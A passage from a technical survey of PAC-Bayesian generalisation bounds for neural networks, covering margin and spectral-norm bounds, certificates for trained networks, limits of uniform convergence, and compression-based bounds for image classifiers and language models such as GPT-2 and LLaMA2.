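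García-Pérez and her co-authors returned to data-free priors, with new training objectives. They describe their results as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which can only be true of data-free priors, because the 2020 certificates in the table above were already non-vacuous. Certificates with data-free priors are harder to obtain and usually looser, but the objection about held-out tests does not apply to them, since the prior is chosen without using any data.

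### Training without a cap

Clipping affects training as well as the certificate, so some researchers have tried to do without it. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, trained on ordinary cross-entropy and estimated its exponential moment from the data. For a prior $P$ and a range of $t$, from 0.5 to 10 in their experiments, let $K$ be the smallest number with

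$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(R(f)-\ell_f)}\right]\le e^{t^2K}$$

throughout the range, where $\ell_f$ is the loss on one random example. Their objective is

$$\hat R(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{tm}+tK.$$

Because $K$ depends on the width of the prior, they estimate it for a grid of widths before training, by drawing networks from each prior and measuring their losses on the training images. Training then adjusts the posterior, the prior's width and $t$ together. Earlier bounds for unbounded losses were of little use. For a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10, one based on a sub-Gaussian assumption gave 5.17 nats, well above the 2.30 nats of an untrained network, and barely fell during training.

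With the new objective, the 9-layer network reached 85.5% test accuracy, compared with 79.4% for the best of the three bounded objectives of Pérez-Ortiz and her co-authors. However, they had chosen their settings to get the best certificate rather than the best accuracy. An 18-layer residual network trained with the new objective reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training with tuned regularisation. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, it reached 68.9%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary training.

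These uncertified accuracies are for the single network at the posterior's centre, often after a second training stage that minimises the noisy training loss and ignores the KL divergence.

The bound is also not valid as stated, even with the exact value of $K$, because the condition on $K$ holds only on average over the prior and not for each predictor. The 2016 linear regression bound has the same gap. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/10,000 to a predictor whose loss is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the rest to a predictor whose loss is always 0. Then $K$ is 0.0074. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $t=0.5$, the theorem would limit the first predictor's risk to 0.006 above its training loss. That training loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the limit fails for about 27% of samples instead of at most 5%.

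The estimate of $K$ is also too low if the training set misses rare images with huge losses. For ReLU networks with three or more layers and no normalisation, the true $K$ under a Gaussian prior is infinite, like $\Psi$ in the 2015 theorem, but sampling a finite number of networks still gives a finite estimate. The objective's value therefore does not certify the network's cross-entropy, although the objective can still be a good way to train a network.

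## From 2018: bounds for a single trained network

The certificates of Dziugaite and Roy and of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues apply to Gibbs predictors, which draw fresh weights for every prediction. Most people who use a neural network, however, run one fixed set of weights. Derandomisation turns a bound on the Gibbs predictor into a bound on a single network.

Two shortcuts exist, but neither solves the problem for deep networks. The first is to use the posterior's mean as the network's weights. If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality shows that the loss at the mean is at most the average loss under the posterior, so the Gibbs bound carries over, but a deep network's loss is not convex. The second is to draw one network from the posterior and keep it. "Disintegrated" PAC-Bayesian bounds cover this case, but Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAC-Bayesian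 Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* that the model is still random. The bound can fail because of an unlucky draw of the network as well as an unlucky training sample.

### Margins for linear classifiers

Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), derandomised the bound for linear classifiers. Such a classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and its margin on an example with label $y=\pm1$ is $y\,w\cdot x$. Suppose $w$ has length 1, inputs have length at most 1, and every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$.

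The prior is a standard Gaussian in every direction. The posterior is the same, except that along $w$ it keeps only the part of the Gaussian above a threshold $\mu$. If $\bar F(\mu)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $\mu$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/\bar F(\mu))$ in any number of dimensions, because the other directions contribute nothing.

A classifier drawn from this posterior has a component of at least $\mu$ along $w$, which moves its output on each training example at least $\mu\gamma$ towards the correct side. The other directions add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1. The classifier therefore misclassifies each training example with probability at most $\bar F(\mu\gamma)$, which is 0.00135 if $\mu=3/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.25$, the divergence is 75, and with 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the binary-kl bound on the Gibbs error rate is 0.013.

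The posterior is symmetric around $w$, so a majority vote among all the random classifiers always agrees with the original one. A majority vote errs at most twice as often as the Gibbs predictor, so the original classifier's error rate is at most 0.026. This rule gives only an upper limit. Bastian and colleagues measured fairness by the difference between two groups' error rates, so they also needed a lower limit and used a different conversion.

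Doubling gives a loose bound if many training examples have small margins, because it doubles their share as well. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's second method uses half the margin as a buffer. It counts a random classifier as wrong if its margin is below $\gamma/2$, and a random classifier that passes this stricter test almost always agrees with the fixed one. The threshold $\mu$ is now twice as large, which makes the divergence almost four times as large. In the example, the second method gives 0.038, which is worse than the 0.026 from doubling. But if 20% of the training examples had margins below $\gamma$, it would give 0.31, compared with 0.52 from doubling.

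Only the second method extends easily to deep networks, because a vote among noisy copies of a network can differ from the network's own prediction.

### The margin loss

For several classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is at most $\gamma$, and 0 otherwise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, also use a ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of $\gamma$. With two classes and $\gamma=1$, these losses compare with 0-1 loss and cross-entropy as follows:

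| Margin | 0-1 loss | Ramp loss | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and a multiple of the cross-entropy bounds it from above. If the margin is at most $\gamma$, the correct class has a probability of at most $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln(1+e^{-\gamma})$. The average margin loss is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by $\ln(1+e^{-\gamma})$. This bound is 1.4 times the average cross-entropy at $\gamma=0$, 3.2 times at $\gamma=1$ and 22,000 times at $\gamma=10$. Low cross-entropy therefore guarantees that few margins are small, but it doesn't guarantee that many are large unless it is extremely low.

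The margin loss lies in $[0,1]$, so McAllester's theorem applies to it. But it is flat almost everywhere, like the 0-1 loss, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

### How far noise can move a network's output

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro extended the buffer argument to deep networks. They credit the argument to Langford and Shawe-Taylor and to McAllester's *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* (2003).

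Let $w$ be the trained weights and $u$ random noise, and write $R_\gamma$ for the average margin loss. If the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input, it changes every margin by less than $\gamma/2$. Hence

$$R_0(f_w)\le R_{\gamma/2}(f_{w+u}),\qquad \hat R_{\gamma/2}(f_{w+u})\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w).$$

A PAC-Bayesian bound for the loss with margin $\gamma/2$ connects the two inequalities. The noise may sometimes move the scores too far. As long as it stays within the limit at least half the time, one can discard the other draws, which raises the KL divergence to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $w$ and all noise distributions that meet this condition,

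$$R_0(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}}{m-1}}.$$

The factor 4 is partly an artefact of the PAC-Bayesian theorem they started from. Maurer's version would reduce it to about 1.

The next step is to find how much noise the network tolerates. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Consider a ReLU network with $d$ layers of weights $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and inputs of length at most $B$. Noise $U_i$ in layer $i$ changes that layer's output by at most $\|U_i\|_2$ times the length of its input, and each later layer multiplies the change by at most its own spectral norm. The later layers are noisy too, but if $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$ for every layer, this adds a factor of at most $(1+1/d)^d\le e$. If $s_i$ stands for $\|W_i\|_2$, the output therefore moves by at most

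$$e\,B\,s_1s_2\cdots s_d\left(\frac{\|U_1\|_2}{s_1}+\dots+\frac{\|U_d\|_2}{s_d}\right).$$

Now take Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. If every matrix is at most $h$ by $h$, then with probability at least one half no layer's noise has a spectral norm above $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. This gives the largest $\sigma$ that the margin allows. With a Gaussian prior of the same width centred at zero, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. The proof first rescales the layers to equal spectral norm, which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. The result is

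$$\mathrm{KL}\approx882\,d^2h\ln(4dh)\left(\frac{B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^2\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in a layer. The prior's width depends on the spectral norms of the trained network, so the proof also takes a union bound over a grid of widths.

### The size of spectral-norm bounds

These bounds are enormous for ordinary networks. For the 2017 network, which has one hidden layer of 600 units and was trained on 55,000 MNIST images, $d=2$, and $h=784$ because each image has 784 pixels. Suppose that $B\prod\|W_i\|_2=\gamma$, close to the smallest value at which any example can have a margin of $\gamma$, and that each matrix has rank one, so each term of the last sum equals 1. Even then, the divergence is about 48 million and the square-root term is 119. Reducing that term to 1 would take about 770 million training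 images. Dziugaite and Roy's optimised posterior for the same architecture had a divergence of 5,144, and Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the 2017 numerical bound is much tighter than theirs.

More training data can loosen a bound even as the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, with one image per gradient step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$ as the sample size $m$ grew. But the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and two spectral-norm bounds, including the one from Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Four times as much data reduced the test error by 45% but multiplied the bounds by at least 2.6. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

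Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, address the looseness caused by giving all weights noise of the same size, since the most sensitive directions then limit the noise everywhere. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly the output reacts to noise in each direction, and derive the noise covariance that minimises the KL divergence while keeping the scores within the margin. Particular forms of the matrix, such as diagonal or low-rank, yield several older bounds as special cases and new ones that are comparable or tighter. But the loss is still the margin loss, and the noise must still keep the scores within the margin on every input of length up to $B$, including inputs unlike the data.

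### Smooth losses and the network at the mean

Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoid margins altogether. Let $\bar w$ be the mean of the posterior $Q$, and define

$$\Omega=\big[R(\bar w)-R(Q)\big]-\big[\hat R(\bar w)-\hat R(Q)\big].$$

Adding and subtracting terms in the 2015 theorem for unbounded losses gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\bar w)\le\hat R(\bar w)+\Omega+\frac1\lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\Psi(\lambda)\right].$$

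The two brackets in $\Omega$ measure the effect of replacing the Gibbs predictor with the mean network, first on new data and then on the training data. The bound needs these effects to be similar, but they don't have to be small. For example, suppose a model predicts $wx$, the loss is squared error, and the posterior over $w$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Using the mean lowers the loss on each example by $\sigma^2x^2$, so $\Omega$ is $\sigma^2$ times the difference between the sample average of $x^2$ and its true average. This difference goes to zero as the sample grows, even if $\sigma$ stays fixed.

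For more general models, they bound $\Omega$ for all means of length up to $R$ at once, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. The loss and its gradient must both change at a limited rate as the scores change. Cross-entropy qualifies because its gradient is bounded and its curvature is at most 1/2. The first part of the bound depends on measures of flatness computed from the training data, multiplied by an unspecified absolute constant. The second part is proportional to the largest change in any example's loss when the mean network replaces the Gibbs predictor. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.25 times that change.

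The bound applies to the training loss without a cap or margin, but it restricts which networks can be used. The theory for networks assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The term $\Psi$ must also be finite, which is difficult to ensure with a Gaussian prior on several layers. Activations between $-1$ and 1 help, because the scores then grow only in proportion to the last layer's weights. With 600 hidden units and $\lambda=\sqrt m$, the paper's upper bound on $\Psi$ is finite if the prior's standard deviation for those weights is below about 0.029.

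### Certificates for unmodified networks

Other researchers want a numerical bound for a network already trained in the usual way. In 2025, Khoat Than and Dat Phan published bounds for such networks, using a division of the input space into regions chosen in advance. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these bounds as non-vacuous, but *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) calls them vacuous.

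Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model $h$ that has a good bound of its own, and compare it with the network $f$. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\Pr[f\text{ is wrong}]\le\Pr[h\text{ is wrong}]+\Pr[f\text{ and }h\text{ disagree}].$$

Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, which are usually more expensive to obtain. The surrogate $h$ can come from PAC-Bayes, from compressing a model, or from training on a small subset of the data. Unlabelled inputs also suffice for any loss that changes at a limited rate with the model's output, because similar outputs then have similar losses whatever the label is. Other losses need fresh labelled data. Bazinet and colleagues keep cross-entropy bounded by clamping or smoothing the probabilities.

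Göring and colleagues split the training data into five folds, and for each fold train a network on the other four. They then classify the held-out images by their nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound on the error rate of the network trained on all the data is a sum of three terms:

- the error rate of the nearest-neighbour classifier
- how often it disagrees with the network trained on four folds
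- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on unlabelled images

For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the measured values are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and each needs an allowance for sampling error. The table shows certificates for fixed networks, as Göring and colleagues report them:

| Method | Data and network | Test error | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
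| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50-layer residual | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 50-layer residual | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

These numbers are far better than any spectral-norm bound, but they rely on held-out data. With 10,000 labelled test images, a measured error rate of 5.8% would give an upper limit of about 6.4%. The nearest-neighbour step also makes the certificate looser than necessary. The held-out fold is a valid test set for the network trained on the other four folds, and that network's error rate on it is never more than the sum of the first two measured values. Testing the network directly on the held-out fold and adding the third term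 would therefore give a certificate at least as tight.

The nearest-neighbour step is more useful for diagnosing why PAC-Bayesian certificates are loose. When Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of an 18-layer network, its accuracy fell to 67%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier was still 84% accurate. They suggest that the last layer's sensitivity to noise is part of the reason.

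Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, reports certificates of 8.8% to 16.1% on MNIST for losses in $[0,1]$, with a penalty that does not depend on the number of weights. Vashishtha puts the prior and posterior on data distributions instead of weights. A training algorithm turns each data distribution into a network, and this step cannot increase the KL divergence.

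However, the certificates are not valid. The paper replaces the KL divergence between the distributions over data with a value computed from the number of images in each of 256 cells. Grouping data into cells can only lower a KL divergence, so this value is a lower bound on the divergence, but the proof requires an upper bound. In the published results, every certificate equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. The cell counts ignore the labels, so a network that had memorised random labels would get a certificate of 8.7% despite a true error rate of 90%.

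### A case where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter doubt that the usual bounds can fully explain why a fixed network generalises. Most of these rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training loss and risk are close for every predictor in some class at once. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, so they consider the smallest class possible. They set aside a fraction $\delta$ of unlucky samples and keep only the predictors that the algorithm learns from the remaining samples. Uniform convergence then requires each predictor's loss to be close to its risk on every remaining sample, not just the one it was learned from.

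In their main example, the label determines a few signal coordinates of each input, and the other $D$ coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32. A linear classifier makes one pass of gradient descent over $m$ examples. It learns the correct weights for the signal, and for the noise coordinates it learns the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. Suppose $D=1{,}000m$. A positive score, after multiplying by the label, means a correct prediction:

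| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier misclassifies only about one new example in 25,000, but it misclassifies every noise-reversed training example. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as probable as the original. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, the unlucky samples that a uniform-convergence bound excludes cannot include a member of every such pair. Some classifier in the class therefore has a tiny risk but a training error of 1 on one of the remaining samples, so even the tightest uniform-convergence bound is close to 1.

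They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points.

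PAC-Bayesian bounds for a fixed network can fail in the same way, because the binary kl limits the gap between training error and risk in both directions. If the divergence is small, the training error of a classifier's noisy copies is close to their risk on every typical sample, including the reversed one. Derandomisation then relates the fixed classifier's loss to that of its noisy copies. If the classifier's error rate is at most 1%, Nagarajan and Kolter's results imply that any margin-based bound of this type adds at least 0.965 to the training loss in the linear example. Bounds that instead add the difference in loss between the fixed classifier and its noisy copies are at least 0.21. The argument also seems to apply to the smoothness-based bound, since Hoeffding's lemma and Rademacher complexity limit the gap equally in both directions.

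Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not apply to certificates for Gibbs predictors, because noise in the weights can mask the distortions. They also exempt training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and any bound that is truly one-sided, though they know of no easy way to obtain one. Nor does the result apply to held-out certificates. The disagreement method works even in the linear example. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier that has only a few weights and a good bound, and that agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs. Fresh unlabelled inputs are enough to confirm the agreement.

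For classification, a class of predictors is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. This is a possible objection, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that there is no conflict, because learnability requires success on every data distribution, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns particular algorithms on particular distributions.

### Thresholds and the limits of priors

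Livni and Moran proved a different limitation in 2020, which applies even to Gibbs predictors. It concerns classifiers on the numbers $1,\dots,n$ that predict 1 for every number above some threshold $k$ and 0 for the rest. These are easy to learn, because any threshold that fits a few hundred examples has a low error rate, however large $n$ is. But for any sample size and any limit on the KL divergence, there is an $n$ so large that every learning rule fails on some distribution with noise-free labels, either because its error rate is high or because its divergence from the prior exceeds the limit. This holds even if the prior may depend on the true data distribution. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) restates the result as saying that no learning rule for thresholds on the natural numbers has a non-vacuous PAC-Bayesian bound.

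A network with real-valued weights can represent thresholds, so the result rules out a PAC-Bayesian explanation that works for all data distributions. It matters little for actual computations, which use finite precision. With a uniform prior over $n$ thresholds, the divergence is at most $\ln n$. For 32-bit numbers this is about 22, and the square-root bound then adds only 0.04 to the training error with 10,000 examples. The result also doesn't apply to priors learned from part of the data. For example, a threshold fitted to half the examples can be both prior and posterior, so the divergence is zero when the bound is computed on the other half.

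### Fragile measures

A third criticism concerns the quantities in the bounds. In a 2025 position paper, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis argue that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, for example, the spectral-norm bounds moved in the opposite direction to the test error when batches were small. Bazinet and colleagues also cite evidence that norm-based measures sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation.

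This is most damaging when someone uses a norm or a flatness measure to explain why one network generalises better than another. A valid PAC-Bayesian certificate still holds, but it can become looser, for example if a new learning rate doubles the KL divergence while leaving the predictions almost unchanged. Certificates based on held-out errors and disagreements would barely change here, because they depend on the weights only through the predictions.

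## From 2019: compression bounds, from ImageNet to language models

If the prior $P$ puts its probability on a countable set of networks, such as all those that a given file format can store, then a posterior that puts all its mass on one network $f$ in that set can have a finite KL divergence from the prior. The divergence is $\ln 1/P(f)$, as in the countable-class bound. If the prior gives shorter files more probability, a network that compresses to a small file has a smaller bound. The bound applies to that fixed network without derandomisation.

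### Networks as compressed files

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea to large image classifiers. Let $|f|$ be the number of bits in the compressed file, and choose a distribution $r$ over file lengths in advance. Give each $f$ a prior weight of $r(|f|)\,2^{-|f|}$. There are at most $2^k$ files of length $k$, so the weights sum to at most 1, and

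$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le|f|\ln2+\ln\frac{1}{r(|f|)}.$$

If $r$ is uniform over all lengths up to $2^{72}$ bits, the last term is only 50.

Their main test was ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained MobileNet, a network designed to be small, set 67% of its weights to zero and rounded the rest to a short list of values. This reduced the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, which hardly changed the accuracy. The file specifies the weights more precisely than a noisy network needs, and correcting for this lowered the effective size to 350 KiB. The drawback is that the certified predictor is again a Gibbs predictor.

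A size of 350 KiB is about 2.2 bits (1.55 nats) per training image, compared with 10 bits per image for a list of the labels. The network misclassified 35% of the training images, so the square-root form of the bound would be $0.35+\sqrt{1.55/2}=1.23$, which is vacuous. Zhou and colleagues used Catoni's bound instead and obtained 0.965, just below the 0.999 error rate of random guessing. For top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five most probable, their bound was 0.89.

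These were the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, but they are very loose. On MNIST, a network with an effective size of 6.23 KiB had an error bound of 46%. The paper estimates that an ImageNet network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have to fit into about 30 KiB for a sharp bound. The binary-kl bound on its error rate would then be about 32%.

Networks that memorise are harder to compress. Zhou et al. trained a 56-layer residual network on versions of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels, and it always fitted the training set perfectly. They could remove half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they removed more, training accuracy fell faster the more random labels there were.

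### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks compressible by restricting the training itself. A network with $D$ weights normally has $D$ numbers to adjust. They set

$$\theta=\theta_0+Aw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random initialisation, $A$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ is a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ far smaller than $D$. Training adjusts only $w$. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $A$, so the file needs to contain only $w$.

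They also rounded each entry of $w$ to one of a few levels, and learned the levels together with $w$. Arithmetic coding, which gives shorter codes to more common levels, then stores $w$ in about $dH$ bits, where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the level frequencies. They tried many values of $d$ and other settings, and added the few bits needed to record the choice to the total code length.

The table gives their bounds with priors chosen without the data used to compute the bound. The last column gives the training error at which the binary-kl bound would equal the published bound, given the file size.

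| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on error rate | Implied training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.4 KiB | 11.6% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KiB | 32.8% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KiB | 58.2% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, starting from a network trained on ImageNet | 1.0 KiB | 35.1% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KiB | 94.6% | 63% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KiB | 93.5% | 73% |

For CIFAR-10, replacing the subspace with pruning gave a 57.8 KiB file and a bound of 100%. The 58.2% bound also predates the 2025 certificates of García-Pérez and colleagues, so those could be the first data-free certificates for CIFAR-10 only if the comparison is limited to Gibbs predictors.

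The ImageNet file is less than a seventh of the size of Zhou's, but the bound is only three percentage points lower, because the smaller network fits the training data much worse. (The text of the paper gives 94.1% for ImageNet, and its tables 93.5%.)

Lotfi and colleagues were more interested in explaining generalisation than in certifying particular networks. When they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound was 100%, whatever the subspace dimension. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks, which exploit the arrangement of pixels, became less compressible than fully connected ones and lost their advantage. SGD gave bounds of 11.55% on MNIST and 74.7% for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, while gradient descent on the full training set gave 11.20% and 75.3%. The noise in SGD is therefore not needed to find compressible networks, at least at these levels of accuracy.

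### Giving the log loss of a language model a maximum

A language model predicts each token of a text from its context, the tokens before it. The natural loss is the average cross-entropy per token, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues gave this unbounded loss a maximum by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for a token and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the smoothed model uses

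$$p=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$, so none costs more than $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits, or $\ln(V/\alpha)$ nats. The lowest possible loss is slightly above zero, and the distance between the two limits is

$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

Unlike probabilities clipped at $p_{\min}$, the smoothed ones still sum to 1, so the bound covers the true log loss of a working model.

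The choice of $\alpha$ involves a trade-off. Smoothing can add up to $-\log_2(1-\alpha)$ bits to the training loss, while a smaller $\alpha$ widens the range $\Delta$, which multiplies the square-root term of the bound. Take $V=50{,}000$, a model that compresses to 150,000 bits, and 8 million independent documents. For a loss in $[0,1]$ the square-root term would be 0.081. In bits per token, the effects are:

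| $\alpha$ | Highest loss | Most that smoothing adds | Square-root term | Sum of the last two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.01 | 22.3 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 0.15 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 17.6 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 2.26 |

The sum is smallest when $\alpha$ is about 0.08, the size of the square-root factor. After training, the researchers chose $\alpha$ from a list of eight values, which adds three bits to the model's description.

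### Bounds for whole documents

The tokens of a text depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example and averaged the log loss over its tokens. They used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. Their main model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights.

A plain random subspace worked poorly for language models, so they combined it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change in each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. At rank 4, this describes the change in a 768-by-768 matrix with 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Their method, SubLoRA, then confines those numbers to a random subspace. They trained the model from scratch in this form and compressed the result. The figures are in bits per token:

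| Training method | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

SubLoRA's bound was the lowest and well below the loss from guessing, but the model was bad and often generated ungrammatical text. The ordinary model was far better, but its bound was useless. Four larger SubLoRA models, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly lower bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10.

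Measuring the training loss on a random sample of 10,000 documents reduced the time to compute a bound from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the allowance for this sampling is about 0.23 bits.

### From documents to tokens

OpenWebText has roughly a thousand times as many tokens as documents. If each token counted as an example, a model's description could be a thousand times longer without increasing the complexity term. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that a bound can count tokens this way without assuming that they are independent.

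Fix a model and let $\ell_i$ be its loss on token $i$. Define

$$Z_i=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]-\ell_i,$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$ and the average is over the tokens that could have come next. Whatever the earlier text was, $Z_i$ has mean zero given that text. A sum of such terms is called a martingale. If the loss on token $i$ has range $\Delta_i$, Hoeffding's lemma gives

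$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ_i}\mid x_{<i}\right]\le e^{t^2\Delta_i^2/8}.$$

We can then average over the last token, then over the one before it, and so on back to the first. The exponential moment of the sum is therefore at most the product of these limits, exactly as for independent losses. This result is Azuma's inequality. With the usual union bound over compressed models, for $m$ tokens and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

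$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_i+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the ranges.

The paper also let the network set a separate $\alpha$ for each token, with more smoothing where the network is less reliable. The ranges then depend on the text, so the proof strictly needs a union bound over values of $t$, but this adds a negligible amount compared with a description of millions of bits.

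Because long descriptions now cost less, milder compression gives better bounds. For GPT-2 small, SubLoRA had a token-level bound of 10.49 bits. Training with Monarch matrices, a structured type of weight matrix that needs fewer numbers, gave 7.65. The published GPT-2 small, with its weights simply rounded after ordinary training, did about as well. Lotfi and colleagues also bounded Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at about two bits per weight, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens called Amber:

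| Model | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Within each family, larger models have worse bounds because their descriptions are longer while the number of tokens stays the same. At two bits per weight, the square-root term is roughly 1.2 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.4 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one.

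The researchers also bounded Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often it followed the last few tokens. The best one used only the previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Using more tokens made the bound worse because the tables became too large. GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits is therefore a stronger guarantee than short-range word statistics could provide.

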